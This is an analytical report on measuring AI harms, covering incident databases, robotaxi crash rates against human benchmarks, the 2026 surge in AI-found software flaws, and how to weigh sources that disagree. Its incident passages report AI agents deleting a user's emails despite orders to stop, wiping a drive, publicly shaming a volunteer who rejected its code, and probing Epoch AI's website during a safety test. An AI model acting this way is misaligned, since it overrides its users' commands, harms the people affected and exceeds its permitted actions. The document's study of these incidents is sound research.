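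The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and a problem, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. An inexpensive language model kept 183,420 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents. There were 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold.

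The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. In another case, a coding tool deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. Most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake, that their method may have merged separate events or missed duplicates, and that the increase could reflect wider use of AI agents or better reporting. The total also depends on the cutoff score, because 516 of the 698 incidents received the minimum of 5. Requiring a 6 would have left 182.

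False positives are also a concern, as they were with Amazon's scanner. If Claude wrongly gave a passing score to 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 would be mistakes. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, far too few to detect an error rate that low. But a constant error rate would not explain the 4.9-fold rise, because the mistakes would have grown only as fast as the number of posts.

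One case suggests how much earlier this method can find an event than the AIID. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw deleted a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. The researchers' data, which end on 12 March, include this event. Incident 1542, which was added to the AIID between May and July, appears to be the same event.

### What the entries can prove

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists. The AI Incident Database (AIID) was modelled on databases in aviation and computer security, which are meant to prevent repeat failures. An engineer can learn from a failure without knowing how common it is.

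New kinds of harm can appear early in incident databases, including kinds that few people would have thought to set up a hotline for. For example, Incident 1828 concerns AI agents that tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during another company's safety test. This happened in late October 2026, and the entry was on the AIID's front page by mid-November. Incident 1587 concerns a security company whose AI-assisted threat report allegedly got another firm's web domains blocked.

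Some entries have better evidence than news coverage. Of the five reports on the AIID's front page in mid-November, four came directly from an affected organisation, a professional body or a city government. Epoch AI described what happened to its own website. After a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka, the city published the time, place and number of passengers. The Kosovo entries are instead valuable because they preserve local reporting that the international press mostly ignored.

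The details in a database entry are only as reliable as the report behind it. Popchanovska and colleagues classified how companies and others respond to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD databases and relying on one news article per entry. They warn that a reported response may be only an announcement.

Counts from AI incident databases can't be converted into a rate of harm. The databases have no consistent unit for an incident, the share of harms that reach them is unknown, and they don't record how much people use each product. A low count is therefore poor evidence that a harm is rare. A sudden cluster of reports is a good reason to investigate, starting with whether an editor had been searching for such incidents.

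### Whether mandatory reporting has helped

Reporting laws could fill some of the gaps in incident databases by making companies disclose harms that no journalist has heard about. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but the reports are confidential, so they don't add to the public databases unless an authority or company chooses to release them.

There was little sign of any effect by late 2026. All 1,331 incidents in the October study of children came from voluntary databases, and the study found no mandatory channel specifically for AI incidents involving children. It suggested adding details such as the child's age band to the EU's existing reports.

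Australia's planned regulator would require companies to report AI incidents quickly, according to the OECD's entry on the June breach. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions as sources alongside news reports.

When such rules take effect, recorded incidents will probably jump even if AI causes no more harm than before. NCMEC's trafficking reports jumped in the same way after a change in the law. Analysts should treat the date the rules take effect as a break in the data. They will still need to know how much people use each system. Self-driving cars are among the few AI products with both legally required crash reports and known mileage.

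## Self-driving car crashes, where reporting is required and miles are known

Since 2021, the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes how many miles its cars travel. Researchers can therefore calculate Waymo's crashes per mile and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers.

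### What companies must report

The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They bind manufacturers and operators named on an attached list, but not car owners or dealers. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a person to watch the road throughout. A crash on a public road counts if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

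| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No duty |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No duty |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No duty |

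The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the account. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost the company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million. This leaves much less to a company's judgement than OpenAI's old threshold for calling the police did, but it doesn't guarantee full reports. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, after Cruise failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

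The 2025 rules are looser than the earlier ones. Companies originally had one day to report a severe crash, according to the law firm Buchalter (2023), and they had to report almost any physical contact with an automated car. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, judged that 78% of the 736 crashes they studied from 2021 to 2024 were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. If the new threshold removed all such crashes, the number of reported crashes would fall by 78% from June 2025 even if the cars drove as before.

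### What the public data leave out

The biggest omission is the fleet size and mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Companies do not have to disclose either, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data. Waymo volunteers its mileage, while other operators publish little or nothing. A company with good results has more reason to volunteer, so Waymo's record is a poor guide to its competitors'.

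Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the written accounts, and some were blacked out entirely. The files also contain duplicates, because companies filed updates and more than one company sometimes reported the same crash. Removing the duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 crashes.

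The companies themselves wrote the accounts that remain. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model classify every operator's crashes from these texts, then compared its answers with the tick-box fields on the same forms. In at least 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the text never mentioned the airbag. The fields showed the automated car striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's classification from the text alone matched in only seven of them. Jang attributes this mismatch to the operators' framing, and used the tick-box fields instead to analyze who hit whom.

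Some fields are misleading too, such as whether a vehicle was towed. Operators tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving itself, and a damaged sensor may be enough to prevent that. Towing counts therefore don't show which vehicle was more badly damaged. In Jang's data, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159.

Reports of automated driving crashes are now published sooner than the data on human drivers. The crashes in Jang's study run to August 2026, but the federal sample of police-reported crashes stops at 2024, so about two-thirds of the crashes in the study had no comparison data.

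### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers published the latest peer-reviewed comparison (Kusano and colleagues, 2025, in Traffic Injury Prevention), which covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

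On its safety website, Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark predicts. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with a predicted 58. Accounting only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

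Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police reports and official mileage in the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The main finding doesn't depend on the correction, because Waymo doesn't apply it to crashes in which an airbag deployed, and those were also 82% lower.

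The method cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) nevertheless described the comparison as one with human drivers "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe". Alongside results from more than 220 million miles, it also said that the research had been peer reviewed, but the peer-reviewed paper on crash rates covers about a quarter of that distance.

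### Three outside checks

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. For a July 2026 preprint, they read the companies' accounts of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring the expensive sensors and the name on the side of the car. They used this method instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered yes or maybe for 64 crashes over 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

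The mix of cities didn't distort that result, even though Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes in total. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The table compares the two analyses, with 95% ranges. Waymo's ranges here are calculated from its crash counts, assuming the benchmark is exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

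| Type of crash | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Waymo, to June 2026 (injury crashes only) |
|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 81% fewer (68–89%) | 82% fewer (79–85%) |
| Intersection, or side-on and angled | 61% fewer (41–74%) | 96% fewer (94–98%) |
| Rear-end, striking or struck | 70% fewer (53–81%) | 48% fewer (36–58%) |
| Single vehicle | 85% fewer (60–94%) | 97% fewer (90–100%) |
| Pedestrian | 76% fewer (97% fewer to 69% more) | 93% fewer (84–97%) |
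| Cyclist | 19% more (62% fewer to 269% more) | 86% fewer (74–94%) |

The overall injury results agree closely. Teoh and colleagues had only three cyclist crashes, too few to show a difference either way, so the apparent conflict in the cyclist figures may not be real. Companies also had to report even a light touch with a cyclist, which a human driver might never report. Only Waymo has claimed the large reduction for cyclists, and nobody outside the company has yet repeated the analysis with more miles.

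San Francisco shows how much the benchmark can matter. Its injury crash rate for human drivers is the highest of any city on Waymo's website, at 6.71 per million miles, but the lowest in Teoh and colleagues' paper, at 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its figure to 4.6, still more than three times as high. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets its taxis use. Teoh and colleagues' estimate that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco is therefore probably too low. It is also imprecise, because 25 crashes against 38 expected is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 58%.

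The check is less independent than it looks, because Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, and the mileage data come from Waymo. However, if Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction would still be 65% instead of 68%. Only an overstatement of about threefold would erase it.

Insurance claims provide evidence independent of crash reports because people file them to get money from the operator. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles, and Waymo staff were again among the authors. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers generally. Liability claims leave out many crashes that were somebody else's fault, so these percentages measure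 something narrower than the crash rates.

Jang's study doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human-driven cars, the ratio is one to one. This fits Teoh and colleagues' finding that Waymo rarely runs into the car ahead, though both studies use the same federal reports. The mix of crash types also can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. A fleet that ran into others at the human rate but was hit eight times as often would have the same one-to-eight ratio.

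Part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars having nobody inside to hurt, rather than from driving skill. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. A smaller share of driverless crashes than human crashes cause an injury, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in it. The airbag reply is stronger because the airbag results show a similar reduction.

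Robotaxis could crash less often per mile and still increase the total number of crashes if they add traffic. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo miscalculates this threshold when it argues that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80%. If a trip replaces no driving, because the passenger would have walked or stayed at home, every extra mile adds some risk.

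### Tesla and the national average

For years Tesla published the distance its cars covered per crash with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, turned on. It compared this with the average for all American driving and presented the gap as a safety benefit. Tesla had real mileage data, which most AI developers never publish, but the national average is a questionable benchmark because people used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer, and Teslas are newer than the average car.

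An invented example shows how large the effect of road type can be. Suppose drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, with or without the assistance. If 90% of assisted miles are on motorways, the assisted rate is 0.65. If 30% of all driving is on motorways, the average rate is 1.55. The assistance appears to prevent 58% of crashes, but the whole difference comes from road type.

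Newer cars also account for some of Waymo's apparent safety advantage. When Swiss Re compared Waymo with recent human-driven models, the reductions in claims shrank slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injury. Those figures imply that people driving recent models have roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general.

Both crash rates must also use the same definition of a crash. Waymo's human benchmark is 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 4.06 police-reported crashes of all kinds. The two figures cover somewhat different areas, but a company that compared only its airbag crashes with all police-reported human crashes could look about 60% safer even if its cars crashed as often as average human drivers.

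NHTSA's crash reports can't establish how safe Level 2 systems are. Most of these cars are privately owned, and a manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically, as Tesla's do, will report more crashes than one that relies on owners. Ranking carmakers by their reports would therefore be unfair to Tesla, whereas comparing Tesla with the national average favors it. A better test would compare the same models on the same roads with the assistance on and off, though it would still be imperfect because drivers choose when to switch it on.

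### When nobody has died

Deaths are what people most want to know about, and they are too rare for most fleets to measure. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 100 million miles without a death, the upper 95% confidence limit on the death rate is 3 per 100 million miles. The American rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Driving that far without a death therefore isn't enough to show that a car is safer than a human driver. At a rate of 1.2, ordinary drivers would have a 30% chance of covering the same distance without a death.

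A fleet needs 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit down to 1.2. A single death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, because the upper limit after one event is roughly 4.7/n. These distances only show that the rate is below 1.2. A car that was truly 20% safer would need roughly 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that it was safer at all.

The national average is the wrong benchmark here too. On the city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 vehicles (not deaths) per 100 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million driverless miles through 2024. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 over the same distance, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to be convincingly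 safer than this benchmark.

Waymo has now driven twice that far, but its website does not list fatal crashes separately, so the rule for zero events can't simply be extended to 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths statistically, and it combines them with serious injuries. This is reasonable as long as readers don't take the 95% reduction as a finding about deaths alone. The total mileage also combines years of different software. If an update introduced a new fault, the miles driven before it would not help estimate the danger from that fault.

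### What could be copied

Regulators could apply much of the crash order to other AI systems. They could name the companies that have to report, define triggers that leave little room for discretion, and count the reporting deadline from when a company first hears of an incident instead of waiting for proof. They could also require what NHTSA left out, which is usage figures and a single record per event. Waymo publishes the report number of every crash it counts, so anyone can look up the case and dispute how the company classified it. AI developers could do the same with anonymised case numbers.

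This would work best where AI does a defined task that people also do, and where failures leave evidence. A hospital could compare how many tumours software and radiologists each miss per 1,000 scans. A company could count the files its coding agents wrongly delete per 1,000 tasks, though it would need comparable records for its human programmers, which few companies are likely to keep.

Fraud, hacking and abuse images involving AI are harder to count than crashes. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a second party with a reason to complain, but criminals can often hide their use of AI from both the victim and the developer.

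Chatbot use also has no equivalent of the mile. Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot rise from 100 to 150 in a year, while its users double and the messages they send quadruple. Reports have risen by 50% in total, but fallen by 25% per user and by 62.5% per message. For misuse, none of these is obviously the right measure, because one determined criminal can do more damage with ten messages than a million ordinary users do with a billion. Misuse also has no human benchmark comparable to police crash records.

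## The 2026 surge in software flaws found with AI

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that may let an attacker break in. Flaws are easier to count than frauds or hacking campaigns because most publicly known ones are numbered in an international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. A VulnCheck employee attributed most of the surge to people searching code with AI.

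A new entry does not itself cause harm and may prevent it, because developers can fix a flaw once they know about it. Harm occurs when an attacker uses the flaw to break in before the victim has installed a fix. In 2026, some sources warned of a leap in AI hacking while others found little change in attacks. Both could be right, because they measured different steps between a model's abilities and a victim's losses.

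Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted the flaws that attackers were newly known to have used in the first half of the year. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells such data.

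| Step | Figure for 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A model can exploit flaws | About seven months ahead of the trend | Epoch AI |
| A model finds flaws | 37,966 findings by 2 November | Anthropic's ledger |
| Developers hear about them | 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed | Anthropic's ledger |
| Flaws enter the catalogue | 100,222 by 13 November, from all finders | Cornelißen |
| Developers fix them | 217 of the ledger's findings | Anthropic's ledger |
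| Attackers exploit them | 495 newly known cases, January to June | Garrity |
| Victims lose money or data | No figure | None |

### What Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic used the term to mean flaws that the software's developers did not know about. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses "zero-day" only for flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available, and counted 90 of those in 2025. The two numbers are not comparable, because Anthropic counted flaws whether or not attackers had exploited them.

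Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing, along with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could secure their software first.

Epoch AI distinguished finding a flaw in code from exploiting it, which means working out the exact inputs that let an attacker in. The announcement had combined the two skills. On an index built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test exploitation, so they support only that half of Anthropic's claim. The British government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber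 capabilities*).

Existing benchmarks for finding software flaws had become too easy to be useful, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had published. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching. May's count was about 3.6 times the 2025 level, so if the organisations had spent four times as much on searching (a hypothetical figure), they would have found slightly fewer flaws per dollar than before.

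The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before Mythos Preview searched it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview was in practice more useful for raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious than for finding more flaws, which saves people checking the reports a lot of time.

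### What the ledger leaves out

By 2 November Anthropic had marked 217 of the 37,966 findings in its ledger as fixed. VulnCheck called that "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 findings to the software's developers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

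The fix rate is 0.6% of all findings, but 4.3% of those that were either fixed or waiting with developers. The second figure is a fairer measure of how developers responded, because most findings had not yet reached them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 "candidate" flaws, and that this review was the bottleneck.

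Even 4.3% is low, and it was barely improving. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, so VulnCheck is right that flaws were being found faster than they were being fixed.

However, 217 undercounts the flaws that Project Glasswing fixed. VulnCheck itself found 442 catalogue entries that credit Anthropic, and developers often publish an entry when they release the fix. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to make 271 extra fixes in one April release, more than the ledger's total.

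VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were true positives, partly because the ledger contained more than 1,600 duplicates. But duplicates are probably real flaws, since somebody else has also reported them. A better reason for doubt is that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. That service leaves more of the checking to developers, and curl is one of the most thoroughly searched programs, so the results would probably be better for other programs.

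Anthropic gains commercially if people think its model is exceptionally powerful, and VulnCheck gains if people think that most flaws are harmless and that they need help to identify the few that matter.

### A stable share of a growing total

The size of the surge is well established, although the counts differ slightly. CVE.ICU, a tracking website, had 97,664 entries for 2026 on 14 November and 48,150 for 2025. VulnCheck's article of 9 November gives 93,450, and the company's count four days later was 100,222, an increase of 6,772. At the year's average pace, the catalogue would have gained only about 1,300 entries in that time, so VulnCheck probably used different methods or cut-off dates for the two counts.

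AI's part in the surge is less certain. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said AI searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". But by July Garrity could find only 1,061 entries credited to AI on two public lists, equal to about 3% of the entries from the first half of the year. The true share is almost certainly higher, because researchers don't have to disclose that they used AI, but Bressers's estimate is an expert's judgement, not a count.

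The figure that sounds most reassuring is the share of flaws that attackers exploit, which VulnCheck puts at about 1.4%. Let C be the number of catalogue entries and s the exploited share. Then

exploited flaws = s × C

If s is 1.4% in both years, the 48,150 entries of 2025 would correspond to 674 exploited flaws, and the 100,222 entries of 2026 to 1,403. Attackers would have exploited about twice as many flaws even though the share stayed the same.

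The exploited share has fallen from 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). It fell because the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while catalogue entries grew by 45%. If the share was still 1.4% in mid-November, about 900 more flaws must have joined the exploited list since June, at more than twice the earlier monthly rate. Either exploitation accelerated sharply, or VulnCheck was repeating its midyear figure.

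The share is also easy to misread because it divides the flaws first known to be exploited in a period by the flaws added to the catalogue in that period, and many of these are different flaws. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 newly exploited flaws had been public for over a year, so they cannot be among the 2026 entries in the denominator. A clearer measure is the share of flaws catalogued in 2025 that attackers had exploited by the end of that year, which was about 1% (VulnCheck, 2026).

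Google counted far fewer flaws, all of them exploited, but its count grew faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's analysts counted 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a 67% increase in the monthly average. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, has a subheading that puts the growth at "almost 100%", but the monthly averages in the article, 10.5 and 18, imply 71%.

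VulnCheck's list grew by about 83 flaws a month, and a third of them were in software for running websites, such as WordPress plugins. Growth could have been concentrated in the flaws that Google tracks, or in July and August, which Garrity's count does not cover. Another list, in Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026), does not show a late-summer surge. It included 73 high-impact flaws for August, 14% fewer than for July. That list ranks what customers should fix first, so the comparison is rough.

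### Why exploitation comes to light late

A flaw appears on these lists only after somebody notices an attack and works out how the intruder got in. Investigators may identify the flaw months later, while examining a different break-in. Google warned that its 2025 count of zero-days might change for this reason. Attackers also take time to start using a flaw, and VulnCheck's data can't separate that delay from the time it took anyone to notice the attacks.

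The median gap between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The evidence appeared within a month of publication or earlier for only 191 of the 495 flaws (39%). If the flaws published in June follow roughly the same pattern, a count at the end of July would have missed about three-fifths of the exploitation that will eventually be found.

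Coverage is also patchy. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on vulnerable machines it runs as decoys. Only 12 of those 61 were on the US agency CISA's official list of exploited flaws.

The quickest indicator is the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, because it requires only a month's wait. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with the figures Garrity gives for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). Attackers were not yet exploiting more flaws quickly, despite the surge in new ones.

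### AI's part in the attacks, and the losses

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of flaws overall. Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely than others to be exploited. But with only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. AI-found flaws are also mostly recent, so attackers have had less time to exploit them than many of the older flaws included in the overall rate.

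Finding flaws with AI is different from carrying out attacks with it. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups followed within the week. The flaw's discovery by AI doesn't show that any of the six groups used AI. Google's analysts wrote only that it was "possible" that attackers were using language models to study fixes and turn them into attacks, but Greig's article ran under a headline that AI "fuels exploitation".

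The best evidence that attackers used AI themselves is the AI-developed exploit that Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced in May. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a system administration tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that Google inferred AI's role from the code, which had textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered. Google also thinks it may have stopped the attack by discovering the exploit first. The case is fairly good evidence that AI was involved, but it doesn't show that the exploit caused any losses.

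None of the flaw counts measures loss. Total losses depend on how many flaws attackers exploit, how many victims they hit through each one, and how much each victim loses. If attackers exploited twice as many flaws but hit half as many victims through each, total losses could stay the same. One flaw on VulnCheck's list may have affected a single company and another thousands.

Verizon's breach report comes closer to measuring real-world harm because it starts from confirmed break-ins. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the report found that the median time to install a fix had risen from 32 to 43 days, so customers' systems can stay vulnerable for weeks after a developer releases a fix. But the breaches in Verizon's report all took place before November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

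### Whether the alarm was justified

After the April announcement, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk "requiring urgent action". British and allied officials also issued warnings in June. By July Garrity had concluded that AI-assisted discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that its impact had been "real but modest". Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer some critics had called alarmist, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

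Garrity's view is the more reliable one for estimating how much harm occurred in the first half of 2026, because exploitation grew slowly, early exploitation did not grow, and the warnings included no measured losses.

His figures are much weaker evidence against the warnings. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so most attackers could not use it in the months he examined. Epoch AI warned that developers and their customers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks, but only if such abilities became widely available. VulnCheck treats the fact that attackers exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if developers had fixed the flaws in time.

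Defenders can't wait for the harm data. Garrity's figures for January to June came out on 28 July and were missing much of the exploitation of the newest flaws. Suppose faster patching costs a hospital £100,000 a year and a serious break-in would cost it £2 million. Faster patching is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by more than five percentage points. The hospital has to make that judgement before anyone can count the attacks, and evidence about capability is a reasonable basis for it. Such evidence is less useful to an insurer setting a price, because nobody knows how many extra break-ins result from a model being seven months ahead on benchmarks.

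The number of flaws exploited within 31 days should be the first good test, once the figure for the second half of 2026 is available. If it stays near 200 while catalogue entries have roughly doubled, that will strengthen the case that the alarm was premature. A figure near 400 would mean that attackers kept pace with the surge, but it would not show how many of them used AI.

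## How to combine sources that disagree

Lists of exploited software flaws grew by 12% to 78% in 2026, depending on who kept the list and which months they compared. Averaging these figures gives a narrow list the same weight as a broad one, and counts a claim twice if two sources took it from the same place. An analyst can do better by correcting for each difference in turn. The corrections need little more than arithmetic, but several also need a guess, which the analyst should state.

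### Fix the question

Sources often disagree because they counted different things. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template for the question, which names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period. If H is the harm and E the exposure in each of two periods, the change in the rate of harm is

change = (H₂ / E₂) / (H₁ / E₁)

In one example, Mengesha and colleagues consider how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. They estimate that this happened in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. Someone could therefore cite these estimates to argue either that chatbots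 are doing more harm or that they are getting safer. The estimates are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot.

Counting different victims can also reverse a trend. In Verizon's data, recorded breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

For software flaws, the definition of the 2025 baseline matters most. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counts 884 exploited flaws for 2025, whatever year they were published. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited only 422 of the flaws published that year. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's count for 2026 had reached 1,363 by mid-November, which is 54% more than 884 but more than three times 422.

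### Grade the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services in NATO countries grade reports with the Admiralty code. A letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source nobody can judge. A number rates the claim, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for a claim nobody can judge. Because the two grades are separate, a source's reputation can't make up for a weak claim, as MIT's did for a time with its 80% figure. The grades below are judgements, and another analyst might grade some sources or claims a step higher or lower.

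| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: somebody used Claude to attack about 30 organisations | B2 | The logs record it, and the admission is embarrassing |
| Anthropic: Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | B3 | Anthropic did not publish the calculation |
| Amazon: 99.6% of its AI-related abuse reports were wrong | B2 | People reviewed the matches, but outsiders cannot |
| MIT and Safe Security: AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks | C5 | The labels had almost no evidence behind them |

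A rating of 1 is the easiest to misuse. An analyst should give it only if the confirming source had its own evidence, so Anthropic's first claim stays at 2 no matter how many articles repeat it.

The code is useful for sorting a pile of reports, but nobody can multiply a B by a 3. Combining reports requires probabilities.

### Update by the likelihood ratio

A report is strong evidence if it would be much more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false:

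posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

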